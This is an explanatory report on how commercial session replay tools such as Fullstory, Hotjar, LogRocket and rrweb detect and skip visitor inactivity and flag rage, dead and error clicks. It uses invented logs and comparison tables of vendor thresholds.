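# Inactivity skipping and event markers in commercial web session replay products

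## What is a session replay, and why is it condensed?

A session replay is a reconstruction of one visitor's time on a website. The site's staff watch it later, in a player much like a video player, to find out why customers abandon a purchase, reproduce software faults and see how people cope with a new design. Fullstory, Hotjar and LogRocket are well-known session replay products. A busy site produces far more sessions than its staff could watch, and the visitor does nothing for most of an average session, so the products shorten each replay and steer viewers towards particular moments and sessions.

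A session replay is usually a reconstruction of a visit to a website rather than a video of the screen. The site's owner adds a script to the pages, and the script logs the state of the page and what happens on it while a visitor browses. The player then rebuilds the page from that log.

### From page to log and back

A session replay needs both page changes and user actions. A browser holds every open page as a tree of nested elements (such as headings, paragraphs, buttons and form fields) called the Document Object Model, or DOM. A page change is any change to that tree, whether or not the visitor caused it. A user action is a mouse movement, click, key press, touch or scroll by the visitor.

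The easiest recorder to inspect is rrweb, an open-source JavaScript library whose name is short for "record and replay the web". Its project page divides it into three parts. The first converts the DOM into storable data, with an identifier for each element, and can turn that data back into a page. The second records page changes and replays them in timestamp order. The third is a player with a pause button, fast-forward and a draggable progress bar. The vendors that rrweb lists as users include PostHog, Sentry, Pendo, Mixpanel, Datadog, Amplitude and New Relic.

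Fullstory, Hotjar and LogRocket are not on that list. In *What is rrweb?*, a programmer's walkthrough of the library, Potters (2025) names all three as users but gives no evidence. So rrweb illustrates the principle of session replay well but reveals little about how those three products work internally.

Recording starts with a full snapshot of the page. After that, the recorder logs only what changes, and each new entry refers to page elements by their identifiers instead of describing them again. Mouse movements are so frequent that rrweb samples them and packs several pointer positions into one entry. The table shows an invented log of this kind, in which a visitor tries to pay on a checkout page. Times are in seconds from the start of the visit.

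| Time | Entry | rrweb's code | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Page details | type 4 | Address of the checkout page; window of 1280 by 720 pixels |
| 0.0 | Full snapshot | type 2 | The whole page as a tree; the "Pay" button is node 42, an empty message box is node 57 |
| 2.1 | Mouse movement | type 3, source 1 | A run of pointer positions ending over node 42 |
| 2.6 | Click | type 3, source 2 | Node 42 |
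| 2.7 | Page change | type 3, source 0 | Node 42 becomes inactive; a new text, node 58, appears in the message box: "Processing" |
| 9.4 | Page change | type 3, source 0 | The text of node 58 becomes "Card declined" |
| 31.0 | Scroll | type 3, source 3 | The page moves down by 400 pixels |
| 33.5 | Input | type 3, source 5 | The card-number field, node 35, has new content |

A real log of the same half-minute would be longer, because the mouse press, the release and the resulting click each get their own entry.

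To play this back, the player first rebuilds the checkout page from the snapshot, then applies each remaining entry at its own time. yz-yu, an rrweb maintainer, explains in *How does session replay work Part3* that a browser's ordinary timer can fire late when the browser is busy, so rrweb uses its own timer, which constantly recalibrates and keeps most entries within one frame of the right moment. Fast-forwarding relies on the same timer. If the viewer drags the progress bar to second 20, the player applies everything up to that point at once, so "Card declined" is already on the page. The later entries then run on schedule.

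The player has to reconstruct some of what the viewer sees. Many pages change a button's look when the pointer rests on it, and a script cannot trigger that state directly. The player therefore copies the relevant style rules under a special label and attaches the label to the element under the pointer. yz-yu also describes page elements that are logged before the neighbour they belong next to. The player keeps such an element in a waiting pool until the neighbour has been added. rrweb leaves the hard work to playback because it does as little as possible while the visitor is on the page, to avoid slowing the site down.

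Privacy settings also remove content from replays. Mixpanel, an analytics company whose replay feature uses rrweb, does not record typed input, page text, images or videos by default. A viewer may see where someone clicked but be unable to read what they clicked on. Potters is too generous in crediting rrweb with "perfect visual accuracy".

### Why the log matters more than the picture

A video of the checkout visit would show the click at 2.6 seconds only as pixels. Software would have to analyse the images to find the pointer, estimate when the visitor clicked and work out which button they clicked. In the log, it can find every click by picking out the entries with the code for a click. It can find a pause by subtracting the time of one action from the time of the next. The visitor clicks at 2.6 seconds and next acts at 31.0, so 28.4 seconds pass without a user action. If that is longer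 than the product's threshold, it counts as an inactive period and the player can skip it. Repeated clicks on one button are about as easy to find, since their entries have the same node number and nearby times.

Skipping inactivity and marking events therefore take little computation, because a vendor can run simple rules over every session it stores without analysing images.

Such rules can go wrong. In the invented log, the bank's refusal appears at 9.4 seconds, inside the 28.4-second pause. A rule based only on user actions would treat the whole pause as empty, even though the refusal explains what the visitor does next. The log also doesn't record reading, so a visitor who studies the refusal for twenty seconds leaves the same gap as one who goes to look for another card.

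A log is also small. Datadog, a monitoring software company that also rebuilds the page from recorded events, expects its recorder to use less than 100 kilobytes of network traffic a minute (about 13 kilobits a second), well below the data rate of ordinary video. These products do use video as an export format. LogRocket's *Session Replay*, the company's guide to its player, describes a reproduction that LogRocket assembles from events its software sends in. Staff can download a clip of up to five minutes as a video file to share with someone else.

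### Where one session ends

A session is what the product counts as one continuous visit. The product needs a rule for when a visit ends, because people seldom signal that they are leaving. They switch to another program, close the laptop or go to lunch with the page still open.

Fullstory ends a session after 30 minutes of inactivity, or after 24 hours of active capture if the visitor never pauses that long. The 30-minute limit applies across all the pages the visitor has open, so activity in one tab keeps the session going in the others. If a visitor last clicks at 12:05 and returns to the same page at 12:30, Fullstory counts one session with a 25-minute gap. If the visitor returns at 12:40 instead, the new activity starts a second session, which begins on a page already opened during the first.

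In mobile apps, the session also ends when the app has been in the background for more than 30 minutes, when the user closes it fully, or when the phone runs out of memory and shuts it down.

Within one Fullstory session, the gap between two user actions can last almost half an hour, because a longer gap would have split the session in two. That is too long for most viewers to sit through, and Fullstory marks the stretches without user activity as inactive periods that the viewer can skip.

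LogRocket's sessions can also span several browser tabs. By default, the player follows the visitor from tab to tab, but a viewer can lock it to one tab to see what happened there while the visitor was elsewhere. LogRocket suggests this for errors that occur out of the visitor's sight.

### Who watches, and how much there is to watch

Fullstory lists its audience as product teams, user-experience researchers, engineers and the managers responsible for customer experience. Potters adds support staff, who can see a customer's problem without asking the customer to share a screen. These groups want different things from the same replay. An engineer with a bug report wants the seconds before the error and the browser's technical logs. A designer may look for less definite signs of trouble. On Hotjar's product page *See where users rage click with session recording software*, a designer at the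 payments company Razorpay describes watching for visitors who seem stuck and hover with the mouse, because something on the page may be wrong.

Nobody can watch more than a small fraction of the sessions these products record. Fullstory (2026) announced on 6 October that its new benchmark report drew on 18.7 billion sessions from more than 2,600 organisations, an average of about seven million each. At one minute per session, a single employee would need roughly sixty working years to watch one organisation's share, though the number of sessions surely differs enormously between a small shop and an airline. In January 2026, Contentsquare, Hotjar's parent company, reported a comparison of the last quarters of 2024 and 2025 that drew on more than 99 billion sessions on 6,500 websites.

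Figures for how much people watch are rarer. Hotjar says that it tracks 1.7 billion sessions a year and that its customers watch 27 million recordings a year, which would be about 1.6% of sessions. These figures come from undated marketing copy and may not be directly comparable, because several colleagues can watch the same recording and Hotjar may track sessions that it does not keep as recordings. Even if the true share were several times higher, the great majority of sessions would go unwatched.

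According to Fullstory's *Digital Benchmark Report 2026*, 93% of the average session is inactive, up from 90% a year earlier. Over the same year, session length rose by 42% but active time rose by only 7%. These figures are consistent, since a session that was 10% active last year would be about 7.5% active after those increases. A player that removed all the inactive time would shorten the average session to about a fourteenth of its length, though how much a real player removes depends on its idle threshold.

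The 93% inactivity figure in Fullstory's announcement is far more useful as a measure of how much dead time a viewer would face without skipping than as evidence of problems on a site. The announcement treats it as proof that longer sessions reflect friction or passive waiting, but it doesn't prove that. If a visitor is active for two minutes, makes a phone call for 28 minutes, and then clicks once more, the half-hour session is 93% inactive even though nothing on the site has gone wrong.

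### The three products

According to the trade publication CMSWire, Fullstory was founded in Atlanta in 2014, and its customers are product and experience teams at medium-sized and large companies. CMSWire also covered Fullstory's purchase of Usetiful, which makes on-screen guides.

Fullstory now calls itself a "digital experience intelligence company", and session replay is one feature of its wider analytics platform. In July 2026 it launched Agentic Session Review, a tool that lets AI coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor review recorded sessions of visitors who may well be people. The assistant opens a session, reads a map of its events, zooms in on the moments that seem to matter and compares the state of the page at different times (Fullstory, 2026).

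Contentsquare, a larger analytics company that acquired Hotjar in 2021, is phasing it out as a separate product. Hotjar's legal entity merged into the group on 1 July 2025, according to Contentsquare's support pages. Hotjar's Recordings feature is called Session Replay in Contentsquare. According to *CSQ X Hotjar*, Contentsquare's guide for existing customers, customers get 30 days with both products side by side. Unless the account's owner opts out, the Hotjar account then stops collecting data, stays readable for 12 months, and is deleted with its contents.

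LogRocket, based in Boston, is aimed more at software developers, and its player shows network requests, console messages and errors next to the reconstructed page. LogRocket's *AI session replay that catches issues before your users do* claims more than 3,000 customers and gives most prominence to Galileo, an AI system that processes sessions and reports problems by severity. LogRocket's *Stop watching session replays* (2026), a press release from March, introduced a chat feature that answers questions such as why sales fell this month, with links to the underlying sessions so that staff can check the answer. By June, according to LogRocket's *The era of self-improving software is here* (2026), Galileo could also pass problems to coding assistants, which draft a repair for engineers to review.

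People still open replays, if only to check what the AI system reported, and these products help them in three ways. Inactivity skipping jumps over inactive periods, fast-forwards through them or shrinks them on the progress bar. Timeline marks are icons, lines or colours on that bar that show when an event occurred, such as a click, an error or a frustration signal (a pattern of events that the product treats as evidence of a struggling user). Ranking gives each session a score or grade, and staff start with the sessions at the top of the list. rrweb's replayer has skipping built in, but as Mixpanel points out, each vendor has to build its own event tracking, sorting and filtering around the core replay. As a result, two products can condense the same visit quite differently.

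## How does the player decide that a user is idle, and what does it skip?

Session replay products treat a user as idle when the gap between one action and the next exceeds a threshold. Each vendor sets its own threshold and decides which events count as activity. In the invented checkout visit, the 28.4-second pause that contains the bank's refusal is longer than the thresholds that Fullstory and rrweb publish, so a player may skip it.

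### Which events count as activity

Fullstory's *What makes a user active vs inactive?* lists mouse events, keyboard events, touch events, scrolling and navigation as activity. Navigation includes moving around a single-page app, which changes its content without loading a new page. Fullstory treats the session as inactive four seconds after the last of these events and colours the inactive stretch yellow on the timeline.

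At around 240 words a minute, a common estimate of adult reading speed, a visitor reads only about 16 words in four seconds, so someone who stops to read a paragraph of delivery terms without touching the mouse soon counts as inactive. Fullstory's explanation of sessions calls clicks, touches and scrolls "heuristics of user activity". They are good evidence that somebody is using the page, but their absence for four seconds is weak evidence that the visitor has stopped. If Fullstory used the same four-second definition for its benchmark report, some of the 93% inactive time in the average session is time people spent reading.

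rrweb allows a longer pause. rrweb's guide gives a default threshold of 10,000 milliseconds, or ten seconds, which developers can change when they build a player on the library. Skipping itself is off until they turn it on.

The code, unlike the guide, specifies which events count as user activity. Socket, a software security company, publishes a comparison of rrweb versions 0.7.9 and 0.7.10 that includes the compressed code browsers run. rrweb has since reached 2.0, so some details may have changed. In version 0.7.10, a function named isUserInteraction counts a log entry if it has type 3 and a source number from 1 to 5. Every entry in the checkout log after the page details and the full snapshot has type 3. The source numbers stand for mouse movement (1), mouse interaction (2), scrolling (3), window resizing (4) and input to a form field (5). Page changes have source 0, so they don't count.

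"Mouse interaction" covers button presses and releases, clicks, double clicks and right clicks, but also touches and the moments when a page element gains or loses focus (the state in which it receives typing).

rrweb 0.7.10 doesn't count loading a new page as activity, because page details and full snapshots have different type numbers from the events it counts. This seldom matters, since people usually reach a new page by clicking, but it does matter when a page changes automatically. For example, if a bank's site logs a customer out after ten minutes of inactivity and loads the login page, rrweb would treat the page change as part of the idle period. Fullstory includes navigation in its list but doesn't specify whether automatic navigation counts as activity.

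Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, has a replay feature in public preview. The company's *How Session Replay works* defines inactivity as the absence of pointer movement, clicks, scrolling, window resizing and text input. rrweb's list is nearly the same, and several of Grafana's settings share names with rrweb's, such as recordCanvas and collectFonts. Grafana's recorder is therefore probably built on rrweb, although the document doesn't name the library.

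| Event | Fullstory | rrweb 0.7.10 | Grafana Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse movement and clicks | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Touch | Counts | Counts | Not listed separately |
| Scrolling | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Key presses | Count | Only through their effects, such as text in a form field | Only as text input |
| Navigation | Counts | Does not count | Not listed |
| Window resizing | Not listed | Counts | Counts |
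| Page changes | Not listed | Do not count | Not listed |
| Threshold | 4 seconds | 10 seconds at normal playback speed | The site's owner can set it |

### How rrweb plays an idle period

With skipping on, rrweb 0.7.10 handles an idle period like this:

1. After it applies a type 3 entry, the player searches the rest of the log for the next user action.
2. It compares the time until that action with ten seconds multiplied by the current playback speed.
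3. If the gap is longer, the player divides it by five seconds, rounds the result to a whole number and plays the gap at that many times normal speed, up to a maximum of 360.
4. When it reaches the user action, the player goes back to the speed the viewer had chosen.

For a gap of *g* seconds, then:

$$\text{playback speed} = \min\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{g}{5}\right),\ 360\right)$$

A 15-second gap plays at 3 times normal speed and a 90-second gap at 18 times, so each takes five seconds to watch. Because of the rounding, the viewing time is usually between four and six seconds. The player reaches its maximum speed at gaps of about half an hour, so a 30-minute gap still takes five seconds, but a two-hour gap takes 20.

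The player fast-forwards through the gap and still shows every page change inside it, so "skipping" is a slightly misleading word. In the checkout visit, the 28.4-second gap plays at 6 times normal speed and lasts 4.7 seconds. "Card declined" appears about 1.1 seconds into the fast-forward and stays visible for 3.6 seconds before the scroll, so an attentive viewer would probably read it.

Many sites show a notice in the corner of the page for five seconds and then remove it. If the notice appears during a 90-second gap in activity, the replay shows it for only 0.28 seconds, which is too short to read and easy to miss. The same notice can therefore be legible in one replay and invisible in another, depending only on how long the visitor was inactive.

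The multiplication in step 2 means that a viewer who watches at 4 times normal speed gets no extra fast-forwarding unless the visitor pauses for more than 40 seconds, which is ten seconds of viewing time at that speed. The threshold therefore limits how long the viewer has to wait, and the idle time that rrweb skips depends partly on the playback speed the viewer chooses. rrweb's ready-made player offers speeds of 1, 2, 4 and 8, and at the highest speed a visitor would have to pause for more than 80 seconds to trigger a skip.

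### When the event list is wrong

A player that relies on a list of input events to detect activity can mistake a busy visitor for an idle one. rrweb 0.7.10 records typing as input only in standard form fields. Many rich-text editors, such as those in webmail, use ordinary page elements instead, so typed text appears in the log as page changes. If a visitor writes a long message in one of these editors without touching the mouse, the player would treat the visitor as idle and fast-forward through the writing.

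Privacy settings can also produce false idle periods. Version 0.7.10 records no input in password fields. Newer versions replace passwords with asterisks by default, which should still leave an entry in the log, but a site's owner can also label a field so that rrweb doesn't record input there. By default, rrweb also leaves out the contents of frames that come from another website. Payment companies often supply the card-number fields of a checkout page in such a frame, and a browser doesn't report clicks and typing inside the frame to the surrounding page. A visitor could spend half a minute entering card details, surely one of the parts a shop most wants to see, and leave what looks like an idle period.

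The player can also fail to skip idle time when a page's own scripts produce entries that look like user actions. rrweb 0.7.10 logs form field changes and scrolling whether a user or a script caused them. If a script scrolls a row of product pictures every five seconds, no gap reaches ten seconds and the player never skips, even if the visitor has left. rrweb's guide describes a later setting, off by default, that marks whether the user directly caused each input entry.

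If the player wrongly marks a customer as idle, it can skip part of the task the viewer wanted to study, and the viewer may never notice. This is worse than wrongly marking a customer as active, which wastes some of the viewer's time.

### What products do with idle time

Hotjar lets the viewer decide whether to skip an inactive period. Its player shows a Skip Inactivity button only during these periods. Hotjar's guide to the player gives no threshold for inactivity. The button is a cautious design because the viewer sees the page at least briefly before deciding whether to skip. It is also slow, since skipping forty idle periods takes forty presses.

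Grafana Labs' *View session replays* describes a "Skip inactivity" control in its player that fast-forwards through stretches without user actions such as clicks, scrolling or typing. Propel Commerce, which offers replays of visits to online shops, does the same by default. Its support article *Why is the replayer fast forwarding or skipping parts of the replay?* explains that playback returns to normal speed when the shopper next moves. The title suggests that the sudden change of speed puzzles some viewers. rrweb's player sends a signal at the start and end of each skip, which a vendor can use to show an on-screen notice and prevent this confusion.

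In July 2024 Amplitude, an analytics company on rrweb's list of users, also redesigned its progress bar so that inactive periods shrink "to a minimum". On an ordinary bar, long gaps leave little room for the parts with activity. If a half-hour session has two minutes of activity and the bar is 900 pixels wide, the active time gets 60 pixels and each pixel covers two seconds, which makes it hard to click on a particular moment. Shrinking the idle periods leaves most of the bar for the activity.

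As a result, distance along the bar no longer corresponds to time, and a 15-second pause can look much the same as a 15-minute absence. Amplitude said the purpose was to let users "focus on important portions of the replay", which assumes that the inactive portions aren't important. Since May 2026 the player has saved each viewer's "Hide Inactivity" setting between replays, and the setting remains on by default for new users. Viewers who never change it will therefore see every replay without its idle time, while those who prefer to see the pauses now have to switch it off only once.

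Grafana can also leave idle time out of the recording. Its recorder pauses after a period without user action, then takes a new snapshot of the page and resumes when the user acts again. The site's owner can change the waiting period or turn the feature off. Grafana Labs says the feature is meant to reduce noise.

Pausing the recorder is much more serious than skipping in the player, because the paused period is never recorded, while a viewer can turn skipping off and watch a gap that the player hid. The timing also differs. rrweb's player can search the complete log for the next action, so it can start fast-forwarding as soon as the last one ends. A recorder cannot detect in advance how long a pause will last, so it keeps recording until the threshold passes and then stops.

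Suppose the site's owner had set the recorder to pause after five seconds of inactivity during the checkout visit. It would stop at 7.6 seconds, before the refusal arrives at 9.4, and resume with a new snapshot when the visitor scrolls at 31.0. The replay would show "Processing" up to the pause and "Card declined" only after it. The bank answered in under seven seconds, and the visitor then spent more than 21 seconds looking at the message or at something else. But a viewer of the replay could easily conclude that the bank took 28 seconds to answer and that the visitor reacted at once. If the page had removed the message before the scroll, the replay would not show it at all.

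Grafana limits the loss in two ways. Its recorder logs when it pauses and resumes, so the gap is visible in the data. Its other monitoring tools collect errors, console messages and network requests separately and link them to the same session, so a failed payment request may still appear in the list of events beside the player. An engineer could then see what the server sent but not what the customer saw. Grafana also masks all text by default, so even without a pause the viewer would see asterisks where the page had "Card declined".

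LogRocket's guide describes a time bar shaded by the amount of clicking, scrolling and mouse movement, from white for no activity to dark grey for a lot. The controls it lists include cropping, downloading a clip and "Glide", which lets the viewer sweep through the session by moving the mouse without holding the button down. It lists no control for skipping inactivity, but LogRocket may still have one, because product guides are often incomplete. Viewers can also skip idle time manually by clicking on the bar where a white stretch ends. An advantage of the shading is that it shows degrees of activity, whereas a threshold only sorts time into active and idle.

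### Five minutes under two thresholds

Suppose a person spends five minutes on a shop's website. They pause four times, for 3, 6, 15 and 90 seconds, and otherwise do something at least every two seconds. The pauses add up to 114 seconds, and the other 186 seconds count as active under any of these rules.

Fullstory defines a stretch as inactive if four seconds have passed since the last action. This could mean that the whole gap counts as inactive or that only the part after the first four seconds does, so the table gives both results. For rrweb, the whole gap counts.

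| Pause | 4-second rule, whole gap | 4-second rule, without the first 4 seconds | 10-second rule, whole gap | Viewing time in rrweb 0.7.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 15 | 11 | 15 | 5 seconds |
| 90 seconds | 90 | 86 | 90 | 5 seconds |
| Total | 111 seconds idle | 99 seconds idle | 105 seconds idle | 19 seconds |

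The 4-second rule counts 111 or 99 seconds of the session as idle (37% or 33%), and the 10-second rule counts 105 seconds (35%). A player that skipped all the idle time would show the session in 189 or 201 seconds under the 4-second rule and in 195 seconds under the 10-second rule. rrweb's fast-forward would take 205 seconds because the viewer still spends five seconds on each of the two long pauses.

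The choice of threshold hardly matters here because the 90-second pause makes up most of the idle time, and both rules count it as idle. Fullstory's definition is ambiguous, and how it is read changes the total more than the difference between four and ten seconds does.

The choice between a 4-second and a 10-second threshold would matter a great deal for someone who works in short bursts. A visitor filling in a long insurance form might stop for six seconds before each of twenty questions. With the 10-second threshold, none of that time counts as idle. With the 4-second threshold, the idle time is 120 seconds if whole gaps count, or 40 seconds if the first four seconds of each are excluded. The visitor is presumably reading each question and working out the answer during those pauses, so a designer who wanted to know which questions are confusing would do better with the longer threshold.

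Playback speed also affects which pauses qualify as inactive. If the viewer watches the original five minutes at double speed in rrweb 0.7.10, the threshold becomes 20 seconds, so the 15-second pause no longer qualifies and plays at double speed like the active time around it. The whole session takes 110 seconds, including five seconds for the 90-second pause.

### What an idle period can contain

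All of these products assume to some degree that there is nothing to see when the user does nothing. If a visitor goes to lunch and the page stays the same, the viewer misses nothing by skipping the hour, or as much of it as the product keeps before ending the session. But the assumption can fail when the page changes without user input, or when the user is working hard without clicking, typing or providing any other input.

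Loading is the most common case of a page that changes without input. Suppose a visitor clicks "Search", keeps the mouse still and waits eight seconds for results. Under Fullstory's rule, the session becomes inactive halfway through the wait. A viewer who skips the inactivity sees the results appear almost immediately after the click, so the site looks faster than it was. Staff trying to find out why people leave could therefore miss the whole explanation. The rule is also more likely to hide longer waits, provided the visitor gives no input while waiting.

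Error messages often arrive at the end of such a wait, as the bank's refusal does. A server that fails quickly may return its message within four seconds of the click, which counts as active time if the player treats the first four seconds of a gap as active. A server that retries for half a minute before failing will return its message well into an idle period. If the player jumped to the next user action, the viewer would see the message only if it was still on the page, and wouldn't see when it appeared.

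Some messages appear only because the user is idle. A warning that the site is about to log the customer out, or a box asking whether they are still there, appears after minutes without input, so it always falls in an inactive period under a 4-second or 10-second rule. A shop could lose customers every day because its checkout expires too soon, and people watching the replays with skipping on might see only a customer returning to an empty basket.

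Reading and hesitation are harder to handle, because the screen may not change and the log contains only a gap. An AI agent leaves the same kind of gap while its model computes the next action. Propel Commerce's *Why do I have long replays with little to no shopper activity?* argues that long gaps can be a useful signal, for example because a shopper who keeps the tab open has probably considered the product seriously. This is a vendor's opinion, not a measurement, and the shopper may equally have forgotten about the tab. User research would be needed to establish what human pauses tend to mean.

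Even if Propel Commerce is right, viewers don't need to sit through the pause. They need to know that it happened, where it came and how long it lasted. Fullstory's yellow stretches and LogRocket's white ones keep this information on the timeline, while Amplitude's shortened bar removes much of it. The loss is more serious when the page changes during a pause, because the viewer then also needs to see what changed.

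Vendors have a good reason not to count page changes as activity. Many pages change constantly without user input because they have a clock, a rotating advertisement or a chat box that keeps checking for new messages. If these changes counted, a countdown that updates every second would stop the player from ever skipping anything. If the same rule also decided when a session ends, a forgotten tab could keep the session going until it reached the product's maximum length. To use page changes as a test of activity, the software would have to pick out the few that matter. An input-based rule avoids that problem by ignoring all of them.

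The approach does most harm at the end of a visit, because a shop that wants to know why a customer gave up needs the last few seconds more than almost any others in the session. Suppose the customer in the checkout log had read "Card declined" and left without touching the page again. Under Fullstory's rule, the refusal falls in an inactive period because it comes more than four seconds after the final click. A recorder like Grafana's, with the hypothetical five-second limit, would stop before the refusal and never start again. rrweb 0.7.10 would show the refusal at normal speed, apparently by accident, because the player doesn't speed up when its search for the next user action finds nothing.

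## How does the software detect frustration?

Session replay products find frustrated visitors by applying rules to the same log they use to find idle periods. Idle periods depend only on when the visitor acted, but frustration signals also depend on where the visitor clicked and what the page did next, so their rules need more settings, such as a number of clicks, a time limit and a distance in pixels.

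Most products mark rage clicks (several rapid clicks in one place), dead clicks (clicks after which the page doesn't respond) and error clicks (clicks immediately followed by a software error). Some also mark erratic mouse movement and quick returns to the previous page. Vendors describe these signals similarly, but their settings differ so much that clicks marked as rage clicks in one product can go unmarked in another.

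### Where the rage click came from

Fullstory's *Using Rage Clicks, Error Clicks, and Dead Clicks*, an undated release post, introduced the three signals together. It presents them as an answer to customers who kept asking how to know which sessions to watch. Before that, staff had to guess what might be wrong with the site and search for sessions that fitted the guess.

The year Fullstory began tracking rage clicks is uncertain. PPC Land, an online advertising trade publication, found that Fullstory dates the tracking to 2015, but that the company's July 2017 trademark application claims first commercial use on 3 February 2017. Both dates could be right, because Fullstory could have tracked the pattern for two years before selling a feature under that name. Retail Dive, a retail news site, also credits Fullstory with devising the measure, which lends some support to the company's claim to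 have been first.

Other vendors took up the idea much later. Datadog added frustration signals in June 2022 and Sentry, an error-monitoring company, in August 2023. Heap, an analytics company, began recording rage clicks in November 2023, according to its *Rage clicks overview*.

### What counts as a rage click

A rule for detecting rage clicks usually sets a minimum number of clicks, a time limit, and how close together the clicks must be. The minimum is at least three, so that an ordinary double click doesn't qualify. Depending on the rule, the clicks must land on the same page element or within a small area around the pointer.

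Datadog records a rage click when a visitor clicks the same element more than three times within any one-second period. Only mouse clicks count, so a visitor who repeatedly presses the Delete key because nothing happens produces no signal.

*Rage Clicks*, a guide from the monitoring company highlight.io, gives a default of five clicks within a radius of eight pixels, in "a 2 second or longer period". The company surely means two seconds or less, since the guide's list of settings describes the elapsed time as a maximum. LaunchDarkly, whose software helps companies release and monitor new features, uses the same three defaults and gives the limit as "within 2 seconds".

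Hotjar's rule requires the fastest clicking. According to Hotjar's *Use Cases for Filtering Recordings*, the user must click the same element five times within 500 milliseconds. The four gaps between clicks can therefore average at most 125 milliseconds, a rate of eight clicks a second. Most people would struggle to click a mouse much faster. The rule probably misses many visitors who are angry but click more slowly.

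*Autocapture*, from the analytics company PostHog, treats three clicks as a sign of frustration if the second and third are each within 30 pixels and one second of the previous click. The three clicks can therefore spread over almost two seconds and 60 pixels.

Sentry's *Rage Click Issues* defines a dead click as a click on a button, input or link after which the page neither changes nor scrolls within seven seconds. A dead click becomes a rage click if the user clicks the same element three or more times within those seven seconds. This is a very loose limit on speed, but unlike most of the others, Sentry also requires that the page fail to respond.

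Sentry has apparently changed its rule since it announced the feature on 10 August 2023, when it described a rage click as five or more rapid clicks on the same element. PPC Land's comparison of vendors gives only that older number, so anyone relying on it would expect Sentry to report far fewer rage clicks than it would under the current rule.

Fullstory and Microsoft Clarity, a free replay and heatmap product, do not publish their numeric thresholds for rage clicks. Fullstory's *Rage Clicks, Error Clicks, Dead Clicks, and Thrashed Cursor* describes the trigger as several rapid clicks or taps in the same area, and PPC Land reports that Fullstory's support staff call the exact definition proprietary. Fullstory's *Rage Click*, a guide for developers, describes a browser event that gives the start and end time of every rage click, so a developer could estimate the thresholds by clicking on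 a test page at different speeds and noting when the event fires.

Microsoft's two descriptions of the rule conflict. *Semantic metrics* requires only several rapid clicks in a small area, while a Microsoft Clarity blog post adds that the clicks change nothing on the page. Without that condition, a visitor who pages quickly through search results with a working "Next" button would count as frustrated.

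| Source of the rule | Clicks | Time limit | Same place | Must the page fail to respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datadog, websites | More than 3 | 1 second | Same element | No |
| Datadog's *Frustration Signals*, Apple mobile apps | More than 3 taps | 1 second | Same element, within about 9 mm | No |
| Sentry, current | 3 or more | 7 seconds | Same button, input or link | Yes |
| Sentry, August 2023 | 5 or more | "Rapidly" | Same element | Not stated |
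| *Rage Clicks* (highlight.io) | 5 or more | 2 seconds | Within 8 pixels | No |
| LaunchDarkly | 5 or more | 2 seconds | Within 8 pixels | No |
| Hotjar | 5 | 0.5 seconds | Same element | No |
| PostHog | 3 | 1 second after the previous click | Within 30 pixels of the previous click | No |
| Fullstory | No number | No number | "Same area" | No |
| Microsoft | No number | No number | "Clustered area" | Only according to the blog post |

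The distances matter most on phones. Datadog's limit for mobile apps is equivalent to roughly 48 pixels on a web page, six times highlight.io's default of eight. A thumb rarely lands within eight pixels of the same point five times in a row, so a site with many mobile visitors would benefit from raising the default. Datadog's guide for Apple apps contradicts PPC Land's August 2026 claim that Datadog's mobile software doesn't detect rage taps.

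Vendors also count the clicks in a burst differently. Microsoft marks each one as a rage click. *What is a Rage Click?*, a glossary entry from the software delivery company Harness, recommends recording one event for the whole burst. Eight rapid clicks could therefore count as eight rage clicks in one product and one in another. A site that switches products can't compare its old rage click count with its new one. PPC Land notes that no advertising or measurement body has set a standard.

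Several vendors let customers change the settings, which makes comparison even harder. LaunchDarkly applies the rule on its own servers rather than in the visitor's browser, so staff can change a threshold without touching the site's code. *Understanding Rage Clicks*, by the analytics company Insightech, advises customers that requiring more clicks or a shorter time gives higher accuracy but fewer detections. Any stricter rule of this kind produces fewer detections, but the claim about accuracy assumes that frustrated people click faster than contented ones, and there is good reason to doubt that.

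### Two bursts of clicks under three rules

Suppose the "Pay" button in the checkout visit is broken and does nothing. The visitor clicks the same spot on it at 2.6, 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 seconds, then waits ten seconds.

Datadog's documented rule requires four clicks within one second. The first and fourth clicks are 1.2 seconds apart, so Datadog should record nothing. By default, highlight.io requires five clicks, so it also records nothing. Sentry records a rage click because the visitor clicked an unresponsive button at least three times within seven seconds.

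Suppose a visitor wants six of an item and clicks a working "+" button five times, a quarter of a second apart. Datadog counts this as a rage click because the first four clicks take 0.75 seconds, and highlight.io does because all five take one second. Sentry reports neither a dead click nor a rage click because the number on the page changes after every click.

| Rule | Four clicks on a broken "Pay" button | Five clicks on a working "+" button |
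|---|---|---|
| Datadog, as documented | Nothing | Rage click |
| Sentry | Rage click | Nothing |
| *Rage Clicks* (highlight.io) | Nothing | Rage click |

Two of the three rules miss the visitor who can't pay and flag the one who is shopping without trouble. The timings are invented to show this, but neither is unusual. People can click quickly when they know a button works, and may pause after each click to see whether anything happens when they suspect it is broken. The page's response therefore separates these two cases much better than click speed does.

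Sentry's condition can miss frustration when a page is slow. If the "Pay" button takes five seconds to change the page, the visitor might click it a dozen times in the meantime, but Sentry would record nothing because the page responded within seven seconds. PPC Land estimates that a user decides a button is broken and clicks again after roughly half a second. Datadog's rule is better at catching this impatience if the visitor clicks fast enough.

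### What the tests of Datadog's code show

OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, maintains a fork (a separately developed copy) of the Datadog recorder. The tests published with the code run it on invented clicks and check whether it labels them as its programmers intended. The tests for rage clicks give these results.

| Invented clicks | Rage click? |
|---|---|
| Two at the same time | No |
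| Three at the same time | Yes |
| One, then two together two seconds later | No |
| One, then three together two seconds later | Yes |
| Three together, then one more two seconds later | Yes |
| Three at the same time, one of which selects text | No |
| Three at the same time, one of which goes with scrolling | No |

In OpenObserve's copy, three simultaneous clicks are enough to count as frustration, whereas Datadog's documentation requires more than three. The cases with four clicks don't resolve the mismatch, because in each of them one click is too far from the rest to count. OpenObserve may have lowered the number, but loose wording in Datadog's documentation seems more likely. The difference matters because under a three-click rule, the visitor at the broken "Pay" button would count as frustrated after all, since the first three clicks took 0.8 seconds.

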